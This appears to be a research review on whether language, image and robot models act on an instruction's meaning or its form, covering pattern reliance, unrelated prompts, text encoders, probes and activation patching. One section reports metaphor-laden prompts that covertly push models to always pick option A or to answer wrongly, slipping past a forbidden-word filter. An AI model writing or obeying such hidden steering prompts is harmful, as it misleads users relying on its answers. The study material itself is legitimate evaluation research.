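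The nonsense sentences are the main evidence that the pattern alone isn't enough. They have the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact sentences, but the model scores only 0.13 on them, compared with 0.94 on the exact sentences. It scores higher, 0.24, on nonsense in another area's pattern, where a model that relied on patterns should do worse. This model lacks the high scores on nonsense in a fact's own area that Shaib and colleagues list as a sign of reliance on patterns.

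Their nonsense can also steer the answer, though, because phrases like "purple happiness" consist of real words. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model continued a sentence about luminous staplers and an Iranian county with "a white light". The pattern may still have had some influence that these words masked. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes a related point about tests that remove part of the input. A shortcut may depend on a combination of cues, in which case a test that keeps only one of them will miss it.

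The paraphrases also count against a purely grammatical explanation. They break the grammatical pattern, but the 13-billion-parameter model still scored 0.84 with them. Its score fell to 0.50 when the paraphrase came from another area, so the model had linked the area to something that stayed the same when the grammar changed. That could be particular words, since the exact sentence and the paraphrase in the table both contain "fundamental association". But it can't be only those words, because the synonym sentence doesn't contain them.

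We learn little from the antonym sentences. Something that lacks a superficial detachment from France is, if anything, connected to France. The sentence is close to a double negative, so a model that acted on its meaning could give the same answer as one that ignored the words.

### Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Shaib and colleagues then tested for the same effect in models trained by other developers. They took prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions, and rewrote them in the same ways. They had no record of which pattern went with which text in training, so they sorted the cases by whether the model answered correctly. If a model got a text right with a certain exact prompt, they counted that combination as the text's own area, and otherwise as another area.

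The first number in each table cell is for the text's own area, and the second is for another area. One task is judging the sentiment of short posts, and the other is the inference task.

| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sentiment | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, inference | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.89, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.21 |
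| Llama-4-Maverick, sentiment | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.83, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, inference | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.73 |
| OLMo-2-7B, sentiment | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.59, 0.24 |

Shaib and colleagues see signs that GPT-4o relies on patterns, and think Llama's inference scores stayed steady because it had memorised the answers. They call the results for both models "speculative" because they don't know whether either was trained on FlanV2.

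The gap should also be treated with caution because sorting the cases by whether the model got them right creates part of it. A model that misjudged a text under one wording is likely to have trouble with it under a synonym too, whatever caused the first mistake. The samples also seem to have been very small. Llama's four own-area scores for sentiment are all multiples of a sixth, and GPT-4o's are all multiples of a sixteenth, as they would be with 6 and 16 cases.

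GPT-4o also scored twice as high on inference with nonsense (0.89) as with synonyms (0.44), which is strange because both keep the pattern. The scoring method may explain this, since it searched the reply for the right label. If GPT-4o answered a nonsense prompt by listing all three possible labels, the reply would have passed.

OLMo-2-7B is the only model in the table known to have trained on these prompts. It again scored low on nonsense (0.15) and much higher on synonyms. In Shaib and colleagues' scheme, that pattern is a better fit for a link between certain words and a task than for one between grammar and a task. They also report that sentence form can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

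### When a garbled prompt still has a meaning

Shaib and colleagues treat "France" as a suspicious answer to "Where is Paris undefined?", but it is hard to say what answer would be better. No place fits the question, so a model that understood every word would have to object or guess what the user meant to type. A helpful person might well assume a typo and say "France".

In a sentiment task, GPT-4o-mini was asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and given three options. It replied that the attitude was positive. In all three published samples of this kind, it seems to have answered as if the "not" were absent. It may have overlooked the word, or it may have taken such an odd question for a mistake. Telling the model that the wording is deliberate would help to separate these explanations.

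Language models can repair far more damaged text. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words in 150 passages with invented ones. They kept the grammar, word endings, numerals and small words such as "the" and "in", then asked GPT-5.1 to translate the result into normal English. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the translations averaged 0.59 against the originals and 0.43 against unrelated passages of the same genre. Models that reason before answering translated far better than models that don't.

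*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives an example from a sports article published on the day of the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The grammar and the two numbers were enough to suggest American football, which in turn suggested the other words.

Grammar and small words carry some meaning, and a capable model can use them to reconstruct more. This weakens any argument that assumes a prompt's meaning has been removed. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on instructions that look unreadable to people followed instructions about as well as models trained on readable ones. The paper attributes this to the models filtering out the noise and inferring the meaning from what was left. Good performance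 on garbled text can therefore be a sign that a model is sensitive to meaning.

In the opposite failure, an instruction's meaning is clear but its form triggers the wrong behaviour. When Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said no, then gave 5+8=13 as the correction. GPT-5.1 answered a list of everyday suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, with computer code, apparently because of the repeated "if". Murray and colleagues attribute such errors to training data combined from separate datasets, each with its own characteristic phrasing. They found these cases with a program that searches for failures, so the examples don't indicate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. But many of the failures persisted when they reworded the prompts, so they probably don't depend on one exact wording.

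### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

Webson and Pavlick wrote their irrelevant prompts by hand. In *Spurious Prompts* (May 2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues instead searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. One they found for school mathematics problems tells the model to follow the "Directive of the Dim Lantern", whose flame burns away the fog until a single step is visible.

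The researchers instructed a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write 24 candidate prompts and keep them unrelated to the task. A filter removed any that contained forbidden words, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tested the rest on training questions, kept the best five and had Qwen write 24 variations on them. They did this for three rounds, then used a separate set of questions to choose the final prompt.

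They compared the results with seven standard prompts, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that writes a prompt to suit the task. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge and story puzzles.

| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
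| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

As with Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant prompts, a good score with a relevant prompt is then no evidence that the model used the prompt's meaning. But the models didn't necessarily ignore their instructions, because most of the instruction was still there. They also received the question, and a question about how many apples are left is enough to make the task clear. The unrelated prompts still asked for a last line beginning "Final answer:" and lacked only general advice on how to answer, which a model can often do without.

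Batorski and colleagues tested the "Final answer:" instruction by itself on the story puzzles, using the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Accuracy was close to chance, and it rose substantially when they added other parts of an unrelated prompt. Those parts evidently helped, but they weren't purely decorative, since one such prompt gives the model a duty to "file the single card" from a drawer of four, which hints at choosing one option. For the other models, the closest equivalent to this control is a set of prompts made mostly of random characters, with a few scraps of English such as "No extra text". On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these and 54.4% with the readable unrelated prompt. The imagery apparently made no difference there, and the scraps of English about the form of the answer may have been what helped.

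Form may also explain why some standard prompts did so badly. Qwen3.5-27B got 54.1% on the school mathematics problems with a standard prompt called Step-Back, and 92.0% with an unrelated one. Since the model can solve most of these problems, many of the Step-Back replies may have failed because they rambled or didn't end in a readable answer.

The researchers found that prompts chosen for one benchmark usually did poorly on another, and they take this as a sign that model, benchmark and prompt interact in very specific ways. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the school mathematics problems with prompts chosen for those problems, but only 14.2% with prompts chosen for medical questions. The largest drops have a simpler explanation, which is that the published prompts for other multiple-choice tests ask for the letter of an option, and a letter is never the right answer to these problems.

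### Steering a model with a metaphor

Batorski and colleagues also searched for unrelated prompts that would make a model choose option A every time. With such a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B chose A in 99.7% of cases on GPQA, compared with 92.2% when told plainly to pick the first answer. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OLMo-3-7B chose A in 73.7% of cases with the unrelated prompt and 24.4% with the plain command.

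Other prompts were meant to produce wrong answers. Guessing also produces mostly wrong answers, so the clearest case is OpenBookQA, where Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 96% of the questions right. It answered 81.0% of the questions wrong with an unrelated prompt and 92.0% wrong with a plain command to be wrong.

These prompts use vocabulary unrelated to the task, but their meaning is still related to it. The prompt for option A describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and asks for "the letter of the first breath". The prompt for wrong answers tells the model to choose the option that "feels like a mistake in the weave". The prompt-writing model had been instructed to hint at the aim without stating it, and a filter for forbidden words doesn't catch metaphors. A model that picks A after reading about the first breath may therefore have understood what the prompt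 meant.

Two further results fit this reading. Prompts of random characters, which had worked for accuracy, made Qwen3.5-27B choose A in only 56.7% of cases, so the model seems to have needed a story it could read. The plain command also worked much better than an indirect prompt when the aim was harder to hint at. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number in 65.7% of cases when told to answer every mathematics problem with one. The rate was 15.4% with a prompt about a seal that accepts only a single thing that nobody can split or arrange in rows.

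A tester could check this directly with a minimal pair, keeping the cave as it is and changing one detail so that only the last breath leaves a cloud. If the model switched from the first option to the last, it would be responding to the story's meaning.

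## What an image model takes from its text encoder

To draw "a white box on a black box", an image generator has to match "white" to the upper box. The text encoder could do this, since it processes the whole prompt, and the numbers it produces for "white" could then also indicate the upper box. Or the encoder could pass on little more than the separate words, leaving the image model to determine how they relate. To find out which part matches the colors to the boxes, researchers change what passes from the encoder to the image model, or examine the image model while it draws.

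### Erasing the context from each word

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed from each word's encoding whatever depended on the rest of the prompt. For "white", they ran the encoder on unrelated sentences containing "white" and averaged the numbers it produced for that word. What is peculiar to one sentence mostly cancels out in the average, and what the sentences share remains. They then gave the unchanged image model these averages in place of the normal encoding. They made three versions:

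- Separate tokens: each average covers any sentence that contains the token. "Housework" and "workhouse" then get the same numbers, because both consist of the tokens "house" and "work".
- Whole words: if a word splits into several tokens, the average covers only sentences that contain that word.
- Position-tagged words: the average covers only sentences in which the word has the same position as in the prompt.

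Only the position-tagged version can distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". The two prompts contain the same words, and an image model can treat a prompt's words as an unordered set unless their encodings reveal their positions. With whole-word averages, the model would receive the same set for both prompts. Text encoders mark positions, and Spingarn and colleagues could recover the exact position of most tokens from their encodings. The position-tagged version marks "white" as the second word of one prompt and the sixth word of the other. The image model still has to infer that a colour belongs to the box right after it, and that the box named before "on" goes on top.

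### How much the pictures suffered

Spingarn and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein on GenEval, DrawBench (another set of test prompts) and captions from the MS-COCO photograph collection. Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compared unlabelled pairs of pictures, one from each encoding, and picked the one that fitted the prompt significantly better, if either did. In each cell, the first number is how often it picked the picture from the full encoding, and the second is how often it picked the one from position-tagged words. The remaining pairs were ties.

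| Image model | DrawBench | GenEval | MS-COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 37.2%, 27.6% | 31.4%, 26.5% | 29.5%, 22.3% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 44.1%, 21.0% | 26.4%, 18.4% | 35.1%, 17.8% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 46.0%, 14.8% | 33.1%, 3.1% | 33.5%, 8.9% |

Position-tagged words did at least as well as the full encoding in 54% to 63% of image pairs on DrawBench and in about 65% to 74% on the other two sets. The full encoding did at least as well as position-tagged words in 72% to 97%. Spingarn and colleagues describe the two as on par, which is fair for Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval but too generous overall, since the full encoding won more often in all nine comparisons. Some ties were also pairs in which both pictures were poor. The difference was smaller among 25 people who judged 30 of the DrawBench prompts. They preferred the full encoding in 20% of cases and position-tagged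 words in 16%.

On GenEval's own checks, FLUX.1's overall score hardly changed when position-tagged words replaced the full encoding (70.4% before, 70.7% after), and Stable Diffusion 3's fell from 66.0% to 63.9%. But even with the full encoding, these models got only about 30% of the prompts about position right, so they had little understanding of position to lose.

FLUX.2 fell from 82.3% to 71.3% overall, but only from 62.4% to 55.8% on position prompts. Random placement would put one object on the requested side of the other at most half the time, so FLUX.2 could evidently infer some spatial relations from words and their order. Its largest loss, from 92.7% to 58.9%, was on prompts that simply ask for two objects, so a failure to infer relations can't explain it.

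Position-tagged words also did badly when the prompt asked for text in the picture, matching or beating the full encoding in only 24% to 37% of cases. Quotation marks normally change a word's encoding, and the averaging removes that change.

### Doing without context and ignoring it

Spingarn and colleagues conclude that image models often don't use the context in the encoding. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that some image models can often do without it. A model might use the context when it is available and rely on words and positions when it isn't.

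The result also doesn't show that image models ignore meaning. If a model receives only words and their positions and still draws the white box on top, it has worked out the relation itself. The experiment is about where the interpretation happens, not how reliable it is, and on reliability, both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 did poorly in the word-order test.

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what each word's encoding contains. The researchers encoded a whole prompt, kept the encoding of one word or phrase, replaced the rest with the encoding of blank padding, and had the image model draw the result. This is a form of activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In 89% of 15,950 pairs of items, the picture showed no trace of the other item. For instance, when they kept only "dog" from "a green dog", the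 picture showed no green. Erasing context may therefore do little harm because the encodings of most nouns and adjectives contain little of it. The test left out relation words such as "on".

In the other 11% of pairs, some context had passed between the items, and it could mislead the image model. For example, the encoding of "pool" from "a pool by a table" produced an image of a pool table. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts whose ambiguous words were likely to cause this kind of error, and FLUX.1 Schnell misinterpreted 94% of them. When they replaced the ambiguous word's encoding with one made without the misleading context, the rate fell to 14%, which shows that FLUX.1 does use the context in a word's encoding.

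The findings may not apply to older image models. SDXL did at least as well with position-tagged words as with its full encoding in only 4% of cases, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 0.2%. Spingarn and colleagues infer that the older design, the U-Net, depends on the encoder to interpret language. But the pictures made from position-tagged words didn't fit the prompts at all, even where single words should have been enough. Both models use CLIP-type encoders, and Kaplan and colleagues report that CLIP puts most of a prompt's meaning into one summary token, so the averaging may have removed more than context. The design also seems to matter. When Spingarn and colleagues trained two small image models with the same T5 encoder, position-tagged words did at least as well as the full encoding in 68% of cases for the newer design and 26% for the U-Net.

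### What attention maps can show

Image models take in text through a calculation called attention. In its basic form, each region of the unfinished picture gets a weight for every word:

weight of word w in region r = exp(match(r, w)) / sum of exp(match(r, v)) over all words v

The match is higher when the region's current numbers fit the word's numbers in a way the model learned during training. A higher weight means the word's encoding contributes more to that region. An attention map shows one word's weights across the whole picture. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes these maps as useful for seeing how a prompt's influence is distributed, but not as accurate outlines of objects.

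Spingarn and colleagues offer attention maps as direct evidence that the image model interprets language. For "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", the map for "green" is spread out at first, then settles on the backpack. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) shows similar maps for a corgi and a teapot. These maps overlap at first, then separate to the left and right.

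A well-placed map doesn't prove that the model understood a relation. The map for "green" would look the same if the model had merely linked neighbouring words. The map might also result from the picture rather than shape it, because once part of the picture is green, that part matches "green" well.

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of a carrot beside an eggplant to Stable Diffusion 2. With the text "an orange carrot", the map for "carrot" covered the carrot. With "a purple carrot", the map followed the colour and moved to the eggplant.

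Another reason for caution is that the maps look clearest late in the process, when the prompt has little influence. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced what activated 20 internal features of FLUX.1 Schnell, which draws a picture in four steps. On average, the text side accounted for 89.9% of the influence in the first step and 5.4% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

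An attention map can also reveal a problem in a part of the model where changing the attention doesn't help. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, compared prompts for objects in ordinary colours, such as a red pizza, with prompts for unusual ones, such as a blue pizza. In SDXL, the difference in attention was clearest in one group of layers, but strengthening attention to the colour word there had no detectable effect on the picture. Strengthening it in a later group raised the share of the object's pixels with the right colour by about 0.6 percentage points, but this gain wasn't significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

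### How small image models place one shape above another

An attention map shows where a word's encoding contributes, but not what the encoding contains. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image models on 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". One model used the T5 encoder and another used CLIP. Two more used random codes that identified each word but carried no information about its meaning or context. One of these two also had a marker for each word's position.

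The table gives the share of pictures that show the right shapes in the right relation, for a wording used in training and for the same wording with "the" added before the second object.

| Encoding | "red triangle is above blue circle" | "red triangle is above the blue circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes with positions | 84% | 86% |
| Random codes without positions | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
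| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

The model with random codes and positions must have computed the relation itself, because its encoding contained only words and their order. Wang and colleagues traced how it did so. At the first step, one attention component matches a word such as "above" to part of the blank canvas and marks where the first shape should go. Later, another component matches the marked area to the word for that shape. Blocking the first component's access to relation words cut accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, while blocking other components had almost no effect.

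The image model that used T5 learned a different method. Hiding the relation word from it had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered its accuracy on relations by 50%. T5 had mixed the relation into its encoding of the second shape word, and the image model got the relation from that encoding. An attention map for "above" would therefore reveal little about how this model places the shapes.

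Wang and colleagues confirmed this with what was in effect a crossed test. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they changed only the encoding of "square", subtracting the part associated with "lower left" and adding a stronger part associated with another direction. The model then placed the shapes to match the altered encoding, although the prompt still contained the words "to the lower left of".

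An image model that takes the spatial relation from the encoding of an object's name can fail when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Adding "the" shifted T5's encoding of the second shape word towards "lower left", and the shapes in the image shifted the same way. The CLIP model also relied mainly on the second shape word but still worked when "the" was added, so this method doesn't always fail this way.

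Wang and colleagues suggest that better encoders may help more than better image models. *CoMPaSS* (2024) also attributes the loss of spatial relations to encoders, and it adds each word's position whenever the image model takes in text. Spingarn and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite and propose training image models on simpler encodings. The difference may come from the training captions. The small models saw only a few sentence patterns, so relying on one word worked well. Large image models see far more varied captions, which may teach them to use several words.

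PixArt-Sigma, the one large model that Wang and colleagues examined, loosely fits this explanation. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. But this evidence is weak, because the model did reasonably well with only 8 of 30 pairs of objects.

### When a requested colour loses

Circuit studies can also show why a picture sometimes doesn't match its prompt. When FLUX.1 Schnell is given the prompt "a white stop sign", it usually draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues found that features active on the words "stop sign" strengthened an internal feature for red, while features for "white" weakened it. The effect of the "stop sign" features was often larger.

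Across eight prompts with unusual colours, FLUX.1 drew the requested colour in 36.2% of pictures. That rose to 56.2% when Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature, and to 82.1% when they also suppressed three text features that contributed to it. The intervention didn't specify the new colour, so the image model must already have had it from the prompt. The intervention also spoiled the object in 13.8% of pictures. It ruined every picture of a blue strawberry, perhaps because red helps make a strawberry recognisable.

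### Number words above ten

Information can also reach the image model without having the right effect. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, asked five image models for different numbers of the same object, starting from the same random noise. They measured how often the larger request produced more objects, leaving out pairs of images with equal counts. A model that ignored the number would score about 50%.

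For requested counts of two to eight, the models scored between 80% and 99%. For counts of 12 to 25, Qwen-Image scored 78% and FLUX.2 Klein 73%, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 57% and FLUX.1-dev 47%. The usual measure, how often the count is exactly right, would not show much of this difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was exact in 4% of pictures for requests from 12 to 30, and a simulated model that roughly followed the number would be exact in only 5% to 7%.

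A probe using one part of Stable Diffusion 3.5's text encoding put large numbers in the right order in 89% of pairs, so the encoder was not the obstacle. Changing the number word during the first few steps altered the count in the picture in 64% of cases, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction. Writing the same number in digits altered the count about as often. The image model apparently hasn't learned how to use large numbers, and a similar gap may be why the negation-aware encoder barely helped with "non-red".

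Stable Diffusion 3.5 can draw large groups. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects, people counted exactly that number in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number.

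## Finding the instruction inside a language model

In a language model, the same layers process the instruction and produce the answer, whereas an image generator has a text encoder separate from its image model. To see what happens to the instruction in a language model, researchers read or change the model's internal states while it runs.

At every layer, each token of the text has an internal state, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The layer updates this list using the states of earlier tokens, but never those of later ones. Suppose a prompt consists of one of these two instructions followed by the word "flamingo":

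- State the animal's colour.
- State whether the animal can fly.

The right answers are "pink" and "yes". At the full stop that ends the instruction, the model has processed the whole instruction but has not yet reached the animal, so its state there can hold information about the task but not about flamingos.

### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from internal states. A tester could build one for the two instructions like this:

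1. Write many rewordings of each instruction.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the state of the last token at one layer.
3. Using some of the rewordings, find weights w and a constant b for the formula score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, where h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the state. The score should be positive for colour instructions and negative for flying instructions.
4. Check whether the formula also sorts the remaining rewordings correctly.

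If a probe can use a model's internal state to distinguish two groups of prompts, the state contains information that differs between them. But the model may not use that information when it answers. For example, the state may reflect an instruction's length, and a probe could detect the length even if no later layer used it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a state, by changing it:

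1. Run the model on the colour instruction and "flamingo", and save the state of the instruction's last token at one layer.
2. Run it on the flying instruction and "flamingo". Without any change, the answer is "yes".
3. Repeat the second run, but at the chosen layer, replace the state of the instruction's last token with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer changes.

If the answer becomes "pink", the copied state affected which task the model carried out. The model must also have worked out the colour itself, since the copied state came from before the word "flamingo".

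Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, make the same distinction between showing that a property is present and showing that a network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same. Only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart.

### Instruction states before and after training

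*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2's developers released the models at several stages of training, so the researchers could compare a base model, which had only learned to predict text, with versions trained on instructions and then on preferences between replies.

They used the two animal tasks, a similar pair about adjectives (give the comparative or the opposite), and four tasks from an existing benchmark. They first checked that the models mostly gave the right kind of answer, such as a colour for a flamingo, even if the colour was wrong.

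The second run in their patching experiment had only a filler token followed by the animal, so the experiment was not quite a swap between two instructions. They copied the saved state onto the filler token and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Their measure was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the answer's position. If "yes" moves from 20th place to 2nd, its reciprocal rank rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

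The copied states helped, mainly at certain layers, and worked best in combination. For two layers i and j, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that

effect(i and j together) > effect(i alone) + effect(j alone)

In the flying task, copying the states at layers 3 and 7 together helped the 1-billion-parameter models much more than copying either one alone. The difference was statistically significant across models and tasks.

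Reciprocal rank could produce some of this pattern by itself, because moving from 2nd place to 1st adds 0.5 while moving from 20th to 10th adds only 0.05. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the model's raw score for the answer, which doesn't have this problem. The animal's token may take in information from the instruction at several layers, so that a state copied at only one layer arrives too late for some steps or is incomplete for others. Whatever the reason, an experiment that changes one layer at a time can underestimate how much a state matters.

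For the probe, a language model wrote 200 rewordings of each animal and adjective instruction, and the researchers checked them by hand. The states formed a cluster for each task, and the probe identified the task correctly in more than 98% of cases. This was true of the base models too. A model evidently doesn't need training on instructions to tell the tasks apart, which makes sense, since knowing what a text asks for helps predict what comes next.

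The probe result is good evidence that the states differ by task across many wordings, but weaker evidence that they differ by meaning. Most ways of asking for a colour probably contain "colour" or a close synonym, and most ways of asking about flight contain "fly". A probe that detected only these words could also score above 98%. A harder test would use a minimal pair:

- State the animal's colour, not whether it can fly.
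- State whether the animal can fly, not its colour.

A tester could train the probe on the ordinary instructions and then see whether it sorts these correctly.

### How an instruction might select later processing

Bigoulaeva and colleagues next traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer. For any input, a model's calculation can be rewritten as a sum of paths, each running from one input token to the output. There are too many paths to examine them all, so the researchers followed only the strongest attention links and kept the paths for which the right answer ranked among the top 100 tokens.

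For most tasks, more of these paths started at the instruction's last token than at any other. The flying task was an exception. Its full instruction had a second sentence telling the model to print "yes" or "no", and the most paths started at the full stop before that sentence. The model seems to form a summary as soon as the text contains a complete request, even if details of the answer's format come later.

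The researchers also recorded which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, took part in these paths. Different instructions used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different heads in the later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the model builds the instruction's state in much the same way for every task, and that this state then selects which later components process the animal. They add that base models build similar states, but that these states can select later components only after instruction training.

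The evidence for this last claim is weaker. Copied states helped the trained 7-billion-parameter models more than the base version, but the 1-billion-parameter models showed no consistent order. The researchers had enough memory to trace paths only in the smaller models. The tracing also only records which heads are active, without changing anything. A more direct test would copy the colour state into a run with the flying instruction and check whether the later heads also switch.

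The instructions and answers were also short, and each instruction came before the question, whereas ordinary requests often mix the instruction with the material. Because the copied state was tested without a written instruction, the experiment doesn't show which one the model would follow if the two disagreed.

### When a perfect probe predicts nothing

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested a case where the copied state competed with other information. Each prompt contained five worked examples, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then a new word, with no instruction. The eight tasks included capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters and judging its sentiment. The main model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

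A probe on the last token of the final example identified the task every time. But when Cheng and Zhang replaced that token's state with one from a different task, the model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they changed. When they replaced the state at one middle layer with zeros or random numbers, the model still got every answer right.

The other four examples explain much of this, because they still showed the original task. The probe could also have achieved its perfect score just by detecting the type of answer. The last token of an example belongs to its answer, and answers such as "CAT", "5" and "positive" nearly give the task away.

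The model did switch tasks when Cheng and Zhang replaced the states of many tokens at once. The table shows how often the model capitalised a word, instead of repeating it, when they copied in states from prompts about capitalising.

| States replaced | Switched task |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the five examples | 96% |
| Only the examples' answers | 94% |
| Only the examples' inputs | 0% |
| Only the last example | 0% |

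This was one of the most successful combinations. The average across all 56 pairings of the eight tasks was 16.7%, and 40 pairings were below 10%.

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the states carry a template for the answer's form rather than the task itself. If so, a state could change a model's output predictably and still be only a correlate of the task. In support, they point out that the successful transfers were concentrated among a few mechanical tasks with similar kinds of output. Their argument from the capitalising task is less convincing. They copied states between two versions of the task, one of which added a full stop, and the transfer rate was 0%. The two versions differ only in form, so this result is strange if the states carry form.

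The two patching studies are compatible. Bigoulaeva and colleagues removed the instruction and counted any rise in the right answer's rank as a success, while Cheng and Zhang left four contrary examples in place and required a complete change of answer. Models may also handle instructions and examples somewhat differently. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that instructions and examples involve different but overlapping sets of attention heads.

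The results show that a failed patch is weak evidence that a model doesn't use some information, because the same information may be available elsewhere. The model needed the state of the first token after the examples, but that state wasn't enough to set the task. Adding noise to it in the first half of the layers cut accuracy by 53% to 100%, yet copying it from another task never changed the task.

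### Similar states, different actions

An instruction can strongly affect a model's behaviour without causing a large change in its internal states. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. They studied two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed the instructions in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms or with more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then patched internal states between the original and altered runs to measure the effect on the predicted movement. Separately, they measured how similar the internal states were.

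In GR00T, reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects on movement but left the overall pattern of internal states nearly unchanged. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words like "left" and "right" have similar states because they occur in similar contexts. A small difference between states can evidently have a large effect on movement if later layers depend on it, so overall similarity is a poor measure of whether a model distinguishes two instructions.

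Nouns had less influence. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene affected GR00T about as much as replacing the noun with a synonym. The models may rely on the scene, which often makes the task fairly obvious in these recordings. For a robot, the scene is a correlate of the instruction, much as the type of question is for a chatbot.

The separation between effect and internal change wasn't clear in π0.5, and the results for that model need more caution. For most of the analysis, Wulff and Cangelosi used a quick approximation to patching. When they checked it against real patching, the results matched closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), where the two methods gave opposite signs for the effect of reversing a direction.

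Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that the experiment also can't show that either model interpreted a direction correctly. They compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration. If the demonstration went left and the instruction was changed to "right", a robot that correctly went right would score badly, and so would one that moved at random.

### What an internal check has to show

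An internal check counts as evidence that a model acts on an instruction's meaning if it meets three conditions:

- **Paraphrases:** Different wordings of an instruction produce the same state, at least in the part that carries the task.
- **Minimal pairs:** Instructions with different meanings produce different states in that part, even if they use nearly the same words.
- **Swaps:** Copying that part from one run into another changes the answer to what the copied instruction calls for.

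The conditions concern part of a state because the whole state also reflects the exact wording and much else. Muratore and Mathis describe a standard way to swap only a part. A matrix P picks out a few directions among the thousands in a state, and the new state is

new state = P × (state from the other run) + (1 − P) × (original state)

where 1 stands for the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. The usual measure of success is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

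That prediction should be specific. Suppose the second run asks about a flamingo, and the copied state comes from a run about a different animal or a different wording:

| Written instruction | Copied state comes from | Predicted answer for the flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fly? | Colour instruction, with a crow | Pink |
| Can it fly? | A rewording of the flying instruction, with a penguin | Yes |
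| Colour? | Flying instruction, with a penguin | Yes |
| Colour? | A rewording of the colour instruction, with a crow | Pink |

In the first row, the answer "black" would mean that the copied state contained the crow's colour and not just the task. A state taken before the animal's name can't contain the colour, but one taken from the end of the prompt can, because the model may already have computed its answer by then. The second and fourth rows are controls for whether copying a state disturbs the model in general.

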